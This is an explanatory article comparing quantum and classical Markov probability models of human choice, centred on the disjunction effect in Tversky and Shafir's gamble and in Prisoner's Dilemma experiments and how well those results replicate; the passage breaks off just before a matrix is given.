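# Testing quantum against classical probability models of human choice

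## Two ways to assign probabilities to a choice

Quantum cognition is a branch of mathematical psychology that models human judgement and choice with the probability rules of quantum theory. Most other models of choice use classical probability, the standard theory taught in statistics textbooks. Quantum models are usually compared with a classical Markov model, in which a mind moves at random between definite states. Both kinds of model give the probability that a person will choose a given action. Their predictions differ when the choice depends on something the person does not know, such as the result of an earlier bet, because they combine the possible cases using different arithmetic.

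Quantum models of choice borrow only their mathematics from physics. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) describes quantum theory, used this way, as a formal framework for modelling thought that posits no microscopic quantum processes in the brain. Pothos and Busemeyer, in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, say they are agnostic about whether the brain uses quantum physics at all. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it does, and critics reply that the quantum states they need would decay far too quickly in brain tissue. A quantum model of choice does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, in *Comparison of Markov versus quantum dynamical models of human decision making*, think it more likely that ordinary networks of neurons produce patterns that the quantum mathematics happens to describe well.

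### The sure-thing principle and the weighted average

A businessman is considering buying a piece of property whose appeal depends partly on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 1988), a reprint of work from 1954, uses this example to support the rule that someone who would take an action if an event happened, and also if it did not, should take it without knowing whether the event will happen. Savage, a statistician, knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except possibly the assumption that preferences form a simple ordering.

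A psychologist can test the rule by running the same decision in several versions. In a known condition, the experimenter tells the participant the outcome of an earlier event, or what an opponent in a game has done. In the unknown condition, the participant decides without that information.

Such an experiment yields rates of choice, and for rates the relevant standard is a theorem, the law of total probability. It equates an event's overall probability with the weighted average of its probabilities under conditions that exclude one another and together cover every case. Write R for a Republican win and D for a Democratic one. Then

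p(buy) = p(buy | R) · p(R) + p(buy | D) · p(D)

where p(buy | R) means the probability of buying given a Republican win. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) sets out the same equation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and spells out its two requirements: the opponent cannot make both moves, and must make one of them.

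Suppose that businessmen of this sort buy 70% of the time when they know the Republican will win and 60% of the time when they know the Democrat will. If they think the two results equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. If they put the chance of a Republican win at 0.9, it rises to 0.69. Experimenters seldom know what weights people have in mind, but the average must lie between 0.60 and 0.70 whatever the weights are. Experiments test whether the rate in the unknown condition stays within the range set by the two known rates. A rate below both, which psychologists call the disjunction effect, falls outside that range.

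Much of the literature conflates Savage's principle with the theorem. They agree when a person would certainly buy either way, because both conditional probabilities are then 1 and so is any average of them. Otherwise they differ, since the principle concerns what one person should prefer and the theorem concerns how probabilities add up. Applying the theorem to an experiment also requires an assumption from outside the theorem, that the rates observed when people know the outcome are the conditional probabilities that apply when they don't. If uncertainty changes how people think about each case, the equation may still hold with different conditional probabilities.

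### Definite states and superpositions

Suppose, ignoring the election for now, that the businessman has only two mental states, one in which he favours buying and one in which he favours passing. In the Markov model he is in exactly one of them at every instant, though he may switch several times before he speaks. The modeller cannot observe which state he is in, and so gives each a probability, say 0.5. These probabilities describe the modeller's uncertainty about a state that is itself definite.

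The quantum model gives each state an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex (a complex number includes a multiple of i, the square root of −1). The amplitude's squared magnitude is the probability of the corresponding answer. Two states therefore have even chances if both amplitudes are 1/√2, about 0.71, or if one is 0.71 and the other is −0.71. The minus sign doesn't affect the probability of an immediate answer, but it matters when amplitudes combine.

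A person with some amplitude on both states is in a superposition. Pothos and Busemeyer use the example of a woman who has not decided whether she is happy. In the classical model, she is either happy or not, and the observer does not know which. In a superposition, she is neither and has only a potential to give either answer. They find this a natural picture of ambivalence, but a single question cannot support it, since a 50% rate of "yes" fits both models equally well. The models make different predictions only when the state changes over time or when people answer more than one question.

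Each model has an equation for that change. With p for the list of probabilities and ψ for the list of amplitudes, they are

dp/dt = K p (the Kolmogorov forward equation)

i dψ/dt = H ψ (the Schrödinger equation)

K is the intensity matrix, a table of the rates at which the mind jumps from each state to each other state. Its off-diagonal entries cannot be negative and each column must sum to zero, so that whatever probability leaves one state arrives in another and the total stays at 1. H, the Hamiltonian, plays the same role for amplitudes, but it must be Hermitian, meaning that swapping its rows and columns and reversing the sign of every i leaves it unchanged. This guarantees that the squared magnitudes still sum to 1. These two matrices contain most of a model's psychological assumptions. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer,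 2009), for example, derives entries of both from the payoffs that the decision-maker faces.

For the businessman the Kolmogorov equation becomes a pair of lines. Let him move from passing to buying at a rate of 0.9 and back at a rate of 0.1:

dp(buy)/dt = −0.1 p(buy) + 0.9 p(pass)

dp(pass)/dt = 0.1 p(buy) − 0.9 p(pass)

Starting from even chances, the solution is p(buy) = 0.9 − 0.4e^(−t). The probability of buying climbs from 0.5 to 0.75 after one unit of time and 0.88 after three, and then levels off just under 0.9. A quantum counterpart is

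i dψ(buy)/dt = ψ(buy) + 2ψ(pass)

i dψ(pass)/dt = 2ψ(buy) − ψ(pass)

Solving this from equal amplitudes and squaring gives a probability of buying of 0.5 + 0.4 sin²(√5 t). This probability also starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9, at about t = 0.7, but then it keeps oscillating between the two values. Busemeyer and colleagues compare the first process to wind blowing sand into a pile, which settles, and the second to wind driving water against a wall, where the wave bounces back.

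The endless oscillation is hard to reconcile with ordinary decisions, in which the observed probability of a choice rises steadily over short decision times. Pothos and Busemeyer therefore assume that people decide by the time of the first peak, which they put at around two seconds for simple laboratory tasks. This is reasonable for quick choices, but it means that data from those choices cannot show whether the later swings exist. Models with many states use the same two equations, and Busemeyer and colleagues date the first comparison of such models, on response times, to 2006.

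### Two routes to one choice

When the election is included, the businessman's state has to cover both which result he has in mind and whether he is inclined to buy, which makes four combinations. If he learns that the Republican will win, he starts with only the two Republican combinations, and if he learns that the Democrat will win, he starts with only the other two. If he learns nothing, he starts with an equal mixture of these two starting states in the Markov model and an equal superposition of them in the quantum model. Deliberation can then shift his thoughts about the election as well as his inclination to buy.

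In the Markov model, the Kolmogorov equation is linear, so an equal mixture of two starting points turns into an equal mixture of the two end points. If he would buy with probability 0.68 after either piece of news, then without news he buys with probability 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.68. This averaging holds for any rates in K, provided that the same K applies in all three cases.

The Schrödinger equation is also linear, so the amplitudes combine in the same way, but the modeller squares them only after combining them. The end states in the table are invented, with numbers chosen to satisfy the quantum rules and keep the arithmetic short. The last column is the sum of the two before it, divided by √2 to bring the total probability back to 1.

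| State after deliberating | Learns of Republican win | Learns of Democratic win | Learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican win in mind, buy | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.42 |
| Democratic win in mind, buy | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.42 |
| Republican win in mind, pass | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Democratic win in mind, pass | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| **Probability of buying** | **0.68** | **0.68** | **0.36** |

The probability of buying is the sum of the squares in the first two rows. It is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 with news of a Republican win, and also 0.68 with news of a Democratic win. Without news it drops to 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, far below 0.68, the only value the weighted average allows.

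The first row shows where the missing probability went. Two routes lead to that state, one from each starting point, and they arrive with amplitudes 0.8/√2 and −0.2/√2. Squaring first and adding afterwards gives 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. Adding first gives 0.6/√2, whose square is 0.18. The difference of −0.16 comes from the opposite signs of the two amplitudes, which partly cancel. The second row contributes another −0.16. In the two "pass" rows the signs agree, so each gains 0.16, and the total stays at 1. For any two amplitudes a and b that arrive at one state,

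|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them when one draws them as arrows in the plane of complex numbers. The last part is the interference term, the amount by which the quantum probability departs from the classical weighted average. For ordinary positive and negative numbers cos θ is simply 1 or −1.

In the real models, as in the example, amplitudes interfere only where routes meet in the same final state. If the businessman's thoughts about the election had stayed fixed while he deliberated, the Republican route would have ended in Republican states and the Democratic route in Democratic ones. The amplitudes would not have interfered, and the quantum model would have given the plain average. Pothos and Busemeyer prove this for the version of their model in which payoffs alone drive the change. A quantum model can therefore differ from the classical answer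 only if it includes a further psychological process that links beliefs to actions.

The known rates also do not determine the interference. Reversing every sign in the middle column, which holds the amplitudes for news of a Democratic win, leaves the two known rates at 0.68 but raises the probability of buying without news to 1. An interference term can be positive, negative or zero, so a modeller who is free to choose its sign after seeing the data has explained very little. How much the model explains therefore depends largely on whether the assumptions that produce H have independent support.

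### What an answer does to the state

Suppose that, before the uninformed businessman starts to deliberate, a friend asks him which candidate he expects to win. In the Markov model, his answer reports a state he was already in. The friend can use the answer to revise the probabilities, but giving it doesn't change the businessman's state, so over many repetitions he will buy 68% of the time whether or not the friend asks.

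In the quantum model, the answer creates a definite state where there was none. If he says "Republican", the amplitudes on the Democratic combinations go to zero and the remaining ones grow until their squares again sum to 1. Physicists call this collapse. He is then in the same state as if he had heard that the Republican won, and he buys with probability 0.68. The same holds if he says "Democrat". The friend's question alone therefore raises the overall rate from 0.36 to 0.68, because the two routes no longer interfere. Pothos and Busemeyer add that interference can also be absent while a person is still uncertain. Someone who puts off thinking about her happiness until after she learns whether she keeps her job will show none.

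Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, describe an experiment in which participants saw faces of varying width and lip thickness and decided whether to "attack" or "withdraw". In one condition, participants first classed each face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy"; in the other, they only made the decision. For the type of face more likely to be bad, participants in the first condition chose "bad" with probability 0.83 and then attacked with probability 0.63; they chose "good" with probability 0.17 and then attacked with probability 0.41. Their overall probability of attacking was therefore 0.59. Participants who only made the decision attacked with probability 0.69, which is higher than either conditional rate, so no weighting of the two categories could produce it. Busemeyer and Wang attribute the gap to two lines of thought that interfere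 when participants don't have to classify the face.

The figures rule out a model in which classifying a face only reports a category already in mind and does not affect the later decision. They do not by themselves show that the decision depends on amplitudes, since naming a category might change it for more ordinary reasons, such as drawing attention to certain features of the face. Repeating the question immediately does not distinguish the classical model from the quantum one. Both predict that the person will give the same answer twice, the classical model because the state has not had time to change and the quantum model because the first answer has just collapsed it.

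### From puzzling findings to a fair comparison

Psychologists turned to this mathematics because some well-known findings are hard to reconcile with classical models, though Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) acknowledge in *Quantum Cognition*, a review of the field, that it is not impossible. In one of the review's examples, people read a description of a woman called Linda, who sounds like a feminist. They judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another, a Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Earlier explanations relied on heuristics, rules of thumb such as judging probability by resemblance, which are intuitive but seldom predict a number. Quantum probability has fewer restrictions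 than classical probability but more than a collection of heuristics, and it promised to explain the separate findings with one set of axioms. It also fit an older idea in psychology that people often construct a preference as they state it.

A model can drop the weighted average without adopting amplitudes. In *Does quantum uncertainty have a place in everyday applied statistics?*, the statisticians Gelman and Betancourt accept that a survey question can change the person who answers it, and that the classical practice of treating all the answers as parts of one fixed joint distribution may then fail. They would allow overall probabilities that are not averages of conditional ones, but they doubt that complex amplitudes are the best way to do this. On their view, data could violate the classical rule without supporting the quantum one.

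Researchers can compare the models by testing a property that only one of them has, or by checking which predicts the data more accurately. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) does both and also raises the possibility of a hybrid model. With either method, the result depends on how the researcher built the models. Suppose participants choose an action 36% of the time in the unknown condition, and a quantum model had predicted 36% and a Markov model 68%. The quantum model may have done better because it uses amplitudes. But it could also be that only the quantum model let beliefs shift during deliberation, that it had an extra free parameter, or that the Markov model was required to use the same intensity matrix in every condition. Researchers try to rule out such explanations by using matched models, a quantum and a classical model with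 the same states, psychological assumptions and number of free parameters. Even matched models differ in some respects, because the intensity matrix K and the Hamiltonian H obey different restrictions, and two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the range of data they can fit. Researchers therefore have to decide what must be equal between two models before a difference in their predictions counts as evidence about the kind of probability people follow.

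## The disjunction effect and how well it replicates

Most comparisons of quantum and classical models of choice trace back to two tasks that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992. One is a bet that people may take a second time, and the other is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, the rate of choice in the unknown condition fell below the rates in both known conditions. Later experimenters have found the same pattern fairly often in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only occasionally in the bet.

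### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked people to imagine that they had just played a game with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100. They could now play it again or stop. In one version they had won the first game, in another they had lost it, and in a third they did not yet know the result. The game is worth $50 on average, so a person who cares only about expected money should play again in every version.

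The same 98 people answered all three versions. According to *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020), they answered the win version first, the loss version 7 days later, and the unknown version 10 days after that. After a win, 69% chose to play again, compared with 59% after a loss and only 36% when they did not know the result. Since winning and losing were equally likely, the weighted average of the first two rates is 64%, and no other weights could bring it below 59%.

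Tversky and Shafir described the effect as most people accepting the second game after a win, most accepting it after a loss, and most rejecting it when the result is unknown. This is stricter than the definition used here, and their data meet both definitions. The pattern also appeared in individual choices, with 26 of the 98 people accepting after a win and after a loss but refusing when the result was unknown.

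Because the unknown version always came last, people might have changed their answers out of boredom or caution. Tversky and Shafir also gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, who had no earlier answers to react to. The rates were 69%, 57% and 38%, almost the same as before, so order is an unlikely explanation of the original result. But the groups were small, and the 19-point gap between the loss and unknown groups has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 points.

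### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, extended the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, defecting earns a player more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, give an example from their own version of the experiment. Two defectors receive 10 each and two cooperators receive 20 each. If only one player defects, the defector receives 25 and the cooperator 5. Defecting therefore earns a player 5 more in either case, 10 instead of 5 against a defector and 25 instead of 20 against a cooperator.

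Shafir and Tversky's participants believed they were playing against other people, but a computer made the opponents' moves. The unknown condition was the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected and 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know the opponent's choice.

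Fairness alone does not explain these rates, although economists often use it to explain why cooperation is common in this game. A fair-minded player has the best reason to cooperate when the opponent has already cooperated, but only 16% of choices in that condition were cooperative. The figure rose to 37% when the opponent's move was unknown and might have been a defection. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025) report in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* that a quarter of the participants individually violated the sure-thing principle by defecting in both known conditions and cooperating in the unknown one.

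### Explanations without quantum probability

Tversky and Shafir's main explanation is that people look for a reason to act, and uncertainty can take that reason away. Someone who has won the first game can play again because they are already ahead, and someone who has lost can play again to recover the money. Someone who doesn't know the result has no definite reason of either kind, and may decline even though one of the two must apply. *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2010) describes the same argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this account, players defect against a known cooperator to get the higher payoff, and against a known defector to avoid the lowest payoff and punish the opponent. When they don't know the opponent's move, they have no particular reason to defect.

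This explanation assumes that people don't work through the possible cases one at a time, which Shafir and Tversky call nonconsequential reasoning. Tversky and Shafir support it by observing that people obey the sure-thing principle once they realize what they would prefer under each outcome. If so, showing people all the versions together should weaken the effect.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky also proposed quasi-magical thinking, in which people sometimes act as if their own move could influence the opponent's, although they know it can't. Such a player compares mutual cooperation, worth 20 each in the example above, with mutual defection, worth 10 each, and cooperates. Once the opponent has moved, there is nothing left to influence, so the player defects. Modellers often use the related idea of wishful thinking, in which a player inclined to cooperate comes to expect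 cooperation in return. Neither idea applies easily to the gamble, which has no opponent.

Knowing the opponent's move may simply change which payoffs a player looks at. A player who knows the move only has to compare two payoffs, and defecting gives the larger one. A player who doesn't know it has to consider all four outcomes, and can then see that both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Hristova and Grinberg describe this as a shift from an individual to a collective point of view.

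For the gamble, Tversky and Shafir offered a more formal account based on prospect theory, which Tversky had developed with Daniel Kahneman. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), a report to the research office that funded the work, summarises the assumptions. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. To see how these assumptions could produce the effect, let the value of a gain be its square root and the value of a loss be minus twice the square root of its size. The square root is used here only to keep the arithmetic easy.

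| What the person has in mind | Value of stopping | Value of playing again |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200; could end with $400 or $100 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Lost $100; could end $100 up or $200 down | −20.0 | −9.1 |
| Second game by itself; could win $200 or lose $100 | 0 | −2.9 |

In the first two rows, the person adds the result of the second game to that of the first, and playing has the higher value. In the third row, the person does not know the first result and ignores it. This moves the reference point to the present, so a loss of $100 counts as a full loss and stopping has the higher value. The shift in the reference point produces the whole effect, because averaging over the two known cases would have given playing a value of 2.9 and stopping a value of −2.9.

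Tversky and Donald Redelmeier found some independent support for this idea. They reported that people sometimes reject a single gamble but accept a series of plays of it, and that people tend to judge a gamble by itself when someone singles it out from a larger set. Prospect theory has had less success with later data on the two-stage gamble. Broekaert and colleagues found that its 1992 version could not properly account for the choices in their online experiment with 1,119 participants.

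Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang consider a simpler explanation, that uncertainty confuses people, so players who don't know the opponent's move sometimes guess at random. Guessing moves the rate of defection towards 50%, and so could lower it from around 90% to 63%. They reject this explanation because guessing could not lower the rate of playing the gamble from around 60% to 36%, which is below 50%. Their argument works only if a confused person is as likely to accept the gamble as to refuse it. People who refuse bets when in doubt would produce a rate below 50% without any interference, which would fit Tversky and Shafir's suggestion that people pass when they lack a reason to play.

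All of these explanations have uncertainty changing how people evaluate their options, so none of them requires people to depart from classical probability.

### The gamble's record

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) published the first challenge to the gamble result in *The Disjunction Effect*. They tested separate groups for each condition, first with the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings and then with lower stakes. They also tested lower stakes with the same people answering all three versions, and ran a version with real money. None of these experiments produced a significant disjunction effect.

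Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), in *The disjunction effect reexamined*, argued that experiments with separate groups cannot test the sure-thing principle, which concerns the preferences of one person. They had each of 55 people answer every version. The table shows their coin gamble results beside the earlier ones. The rates for the two later experiments are calculated from Broekaert and colleagues' counts of how many people gave each combination of answers in the experiments with repeated answers.

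| Experiment | People | Played after a win | Played after a loss | Played when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% |
| Kühberger and colleagues, same people | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, same people | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% |

In the Austrian experiment, the unknown rate lies between the two known rates, as the weighted average requires. The main difference from 1992 is in the loss condition, where only 13 of 35 people wanted to play again. The effect occurs only if the unknown rate falls below both known rates, so it is harder to observe when few people play after a loss. Anything that discourages people from playing after a loss, such as the size of the stakes or their attitude to risk, can therefore hide the effect.

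Lambdin and Burdsal's rates show the pattern, but weakly. Twelve people played after a loss and declined when the result was unknown, while seven did the reverse. If the two conditions did not really differ, an imbalance at least this large would still occur about a third of the time. The result is compatible with either a modest disjunction effect or none.

The timing of the questions may explain part of the difference. Tversky and Shafir spread the three versions over more than two weeks. The later experimenters presented them together in random order, which makes it easy for people to notice that they would play in either known case. Tversky and Shafir expected the effect to disappear when people noticed this. But timing cannot explain the Austrian results with separate groups, since those participants saw only one version each, as in the 1992 experiment that found the effect.

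A larger test in 2021 had a similar outcome. Ziano and colleagues closely repeated two of the 1992 problems with 890 people recruited online. They measured the link between condition and choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For the gamble, V was 0.26 in the original and 0.11 in the replication, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.20, which includes zero. V can overstate the disjunction effect because it reflects any difference among the three conditions, including a difference between winners and losers that is unrelated to the effect.

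In the other problem, people could pay to postpone a decision about a holiday. The replication found a stronger association than the original study did (0.30 against 0.22). This makes it hard to blame careless online participants for the failure to replicate the gamble result. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome for *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* as mixed.

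The wording of the unknown condition could also matter. "You don't know the result" doesn't mean quite the same as "you have either won or lost", and Broekaert and colleagues deliberately wrote the unknown condition as an explicit "either/or". Bagassi and Macchi rewrote the problem in 2006 and concluded that uncertainty was not the crucial factor in the effect. The order of the conditions and people's attitude to risk also seem to matter. In Broekaert and colleagues' experiment, more risk-averse people showed a disjunction effect when the known conditions came first and an inflation effect when the unknown condition came first.

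The original gamble result is therefore weak evidence for a general claim about human choice. The effect may well occur in some people in some versions of the task, but experimenters who repeat it have no good reason to expect rates near 69%, 59% and 36%. This also weakens the argument that participants were not just confused, which depends on a rate well below 50% when the outcome is unknown.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma record

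The effect has replicated more reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though its size varies a great deal. Li and Taplin (2002) again had participants play against a computer that they believed was a person. Participants defected 83% of the time when they knew their opponent had defected, 66% when they knew it had cooperated, and 60% when they did not know its choice. The last rate is only 6 points below the lower of the other two, compared with 21 points in the original study.

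Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang wanted a stronger test without deception. They told 88 students at Indiana University that their opponents were computer agents, and paid the students between $5 and $20 depending on their decisions. Each student played 40 games, 18 of which were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with six sets of payoffs each appearing once in each of three conditions. Students defected 91% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew it had cooperated and 66% when they didn't know its move. Both differences from the unknown condition were far too large to be due to chance.

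The effect was almost as large as in 1992, so people do not need to believe in a human opponent to show it. This is a problem for quasi-magical thinking, which works best as an explanation when the player imagines a like-minded human opponent, though Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang point out that people may treat computers in a similar way. The design is also flawed because each set of payoffs always appeared in the unknown condition before the two known ones. If students gradually learned that defecting earned them more, they would have defected more in the known conditions for that reason alone. The 22 other games mixed in with the Prisoner's Dilemmas would not remove this bias.

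Hristova and Grinberg tested whether the effect depends on how difficult the task is. Some of their games had round payoffs, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and others had payoffs that are harder to compare, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. The incentives were nearly the same in both. Thirty-three people played 80 games against a computer, 18 of them Prisoner's Dilemmas, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In a second experiment, 27 other people played the same games after learning that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session. This was meant to suppress any feeling that their choices could affect the computer's.

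The table gives all these results as defection rates. The last column is the lower known rate minus the unknown rate, so a positive number means a disjunction effect.

| Experiment | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Move unknown | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% | 6 |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 91% | 84% | 66% | 18 |
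| Hristova and Grinberg, complex payoffs | 88% | 89% | 73% | 15 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 94% | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, complex payoffs, moves fixed beforehand | 93% | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs, moves fixed beforehand | 90% | 84% | 86% | −2 |

The unknown rate was significantly below both known rates in only one of the four cases, when the payoffs were complex and fixed moves were not mentioned. The eye movements fit the idea that difficulty matters. People in the first experiment looked at their own payoffs for an average of 2.27 seconds when these were complex and 1.88 seconds when they were round. When they knew the opponent's move, they mostly ignored the payoffs it had ruled out, which made the comparison easier.

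These experiments were small, with each rate based on only 80 to 100 choices. A significant effect with one set of payoffs but not another does not establish that the effect differs between them. In the experiment with fixed moves, people also spent about a third less time looking at their payoffs, so the instruction may have changed how closely they studied the game as well as what they believed about the opponent. Still, if rounding the payoffs can shrink the effect, part of it comes from the effort of comparing numbers, which neither a quantum nor a classical model captures unless the modeller builds it in.

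In an earlier study, *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, Croson (1999) had instead concluded that complexity plays no role, but Hristova and Grinberg object that its games were not dilemmas. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report that Tesař repeated the comparison between known and unknown moves in 2020 and again found the disjunction effect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma effect is therefore reasonably well established in group averages. Several research groups have found it, with and without deception, and none of the experiments above clearly found the opposite. Its size is much less certain. The gap ranges from nothing to about 20 points and seems to depend on task features that have little to do with whether the opponent's move is known.

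Modellers have often worked with an average of several experiments rather than a single one. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang listed their own rates beside those of Shafir and Tversky, Croson, and Li and Taplin. The defection rates in the four studies average about 0.84 against a known defector, 0.66 against a known cooperator and 0.55 when the other player's move is unknown. Pothos and Busemeyer fitted their 2009 model to these averages.

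The average gives each experiment equal weight regardless of size, and Croson's experiment measured something different from the other three. Croson did not tell players what the opponent had done. Instead, some players predicted the opponent's move before choosing, and others chose without predicting. The "known" rates of 67% and 32% in the list come from players who had predicted defection and cooperation, respectively, and the "unknown" rate of 30% comes from those who made no prediction. Unlike information from the experimenter, which is the same for everyone who receives it, a prediction is the player's own opinion and may already reflect what that player intends to do.

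Without Croson's figures, the average rates become 0.90 and 0.78 when the opponent's move is known and 0.63 when it is unknown. The gap between the lower known rate and the unknown rate grows from about 12 points to 15, so including Croson's figures makes the effect look smaller than it was in the experiments that told people the opponent's move. Including them also lowers the unknown rate to 0.55, close to the 0.50 that random guessing would produce. A model that reproduces the three averages with Croson included therefore fits a mixture of two kinds of experiment, and those averages don't rule out confusion as an explanation.

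## The Prisoner's Dilemma modelled both ways

In 2009 Pothos and Busemeyer built a quantum model and a Markov model of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the same psychological assumptions. They compared both with average defection rates of 0.84 when players knew their opponent had defected, 0.66 when they knew their opponent had cooperated, and 0.55 when they didn't know their opponent's move. They proved that their Markov model cannot produce all three rates and found parameter values at which the quantum model comes close to them.

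The 2009 model improved on a quantum model that Busemeyer and colleagues had published in 2006 with their Indiana experiment. The older model had four adjustable parameters, including the time a player takes to decide. It matched the three rates in the two-stage gamble perfectly, but a model with four free parameters can usually match three rates. The 2009 model has two parameters, and its form comes from the game's payoffs and a tendency that psychologists had already documented in other settings.

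### Four states and three starting points

In both models, a player has a belief about the opponent's move and an intention about their own, which gives four possible states, labelled DD, DC, CD and CC. The first letter is the move the player expects from the opponent, and the second is the move the player intends to make. For example, a player in state CD expects the opponent to cooperate and intends to defect.

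The starting state depends on what the player knows. In the table, each cell gives the Markov probability first and the quantum amplitude second.

| State | Knows opponent defected | Knows opponent cooperated | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.5 / 0.71 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 |
| DC | 0.5 / 0.71 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 |
| CD | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.5 |
| CC | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.5 |

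All players start with no leaning towards either action, and players who don't know the opponent's move also start with no leaning in their beliefs about it. Deliberation then changes the state for a time t, after which the player acts. The probability of defecting is the sum of the probabilities of the two states in which the player defects. This is p(DD) + p(CD) in the Markov model and |ψ(DD)|² + |ψ(CD)|² in the quantum model.

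A simpler quantum model would use only two dimensions and treat belief and action as questions that cannot both have definite answers at once. Pothos and Busemeyer rejected it because it would have to obey double stochasticity, which the observed rates violate. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009) use the same constraint as a separate test in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*.

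### What the payoffs do

The payoffs enter through a parameter μ, which stands for the advantage of defecting. In the example game, defecting earns 5 more whatever the opponent does, so μ is the same for both beliefs. It changes the player's intention through the intensity matrix K_A in the Markov model and through the Hamiltonian H_A in the quantum model. Each is a four-by-four matrix made of two identical blocks, one for each belief, with zeros everywhere else. The block looks like this:

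| | K_A, from defect | K_A, from cooperate | H_A, from defect | H_A, from cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To defect | −1 | μ | μ/√(1+μ²) | 1/√(1+μ²) |
| To cooperate | 1 | −μ | 1/√(1+μ²) | −μ/√(1+μ²) |

In the Markov model, a player who intends to cooperate switches to defecting at rate μ, and a player who intends to defect switches back at rate 1. Solving the two equations with only these matrices at work gives

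Markov: p(defect) = μ/(1+μ) − [μ/(1+μ) − ½] e^(−(1+μ)t)

Quantum: p(defect) = ½ + [μ/(1+μ²)] sin² t

The Markov and quantum probabilities both start at one half. The Markov probability moves steadily to μ/(1+μ) and stays there, while the quantum probability reaches its first peak at t = π/2 and then falls.

Both models use the symbol μ, but on different scales. A player is indifferent at μ = 1 in the Markov model and at μ = 0 in the quantum model. In the quantum model, the peak probability of defection reaches 1 at μ = 1 and falls as μ rises further, so Pothos and Busemeyer keep μ between −1 and 1. A payoff advantage of 5 therefore needs rescaling before it can enter the Hamiltonian. The payoffs make μ positive and equal for both beliefs, but its size comes from fitting the model to the choices.

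Neither model produces a disjunction effect from payoffs alone. The quantum model gives a defection rate of 0.5 + 0.51/1.26 = 0.905 in all three conditions when t = π/2 and μ = 0.51, the value that fits the Prisoner's Dilemma data.

### What intentions do to beliefs

The second influence is cognitive dissonance, the tendency of people to change their beliefs to suit their actions. A player who is inclined to cooperate comes to expect cooperation, and a player who is inclined to defect comes to expect defection. In a 2012 commentary, Busemeyer and Pothos (2012), in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, decided that "social projection" was a more accurate name for it, meaning the assumption that other people will do as one does oneself. The parameter γ sets its strength. In the Markov model it works through the matrix K_B:

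| K_B | from DD | from DC | from CD | from CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to DD | −1 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| to DC | 0 | −γ | 0 | 1 |
| to CD | 1 | 0 | −γ | 0 |
| to CC | 0 | γ | 0 | −1 |

The column for CD describes a player who intends to defect and expects cooperation. This player comes to expect defection at rate γ, and the column for DD gives the rate of return, which is 1. The other two columns do the same for a player who intends to cooperate. If γ is greater than 1, beliefs tend to shift to match intentions. With γ = 10 and no influence from payoffs, about 91% of uninformed players hold matching beliefs and intentions after one unit of time.

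The quantum counterpart H_B is −γ/√2 times the following matrix:

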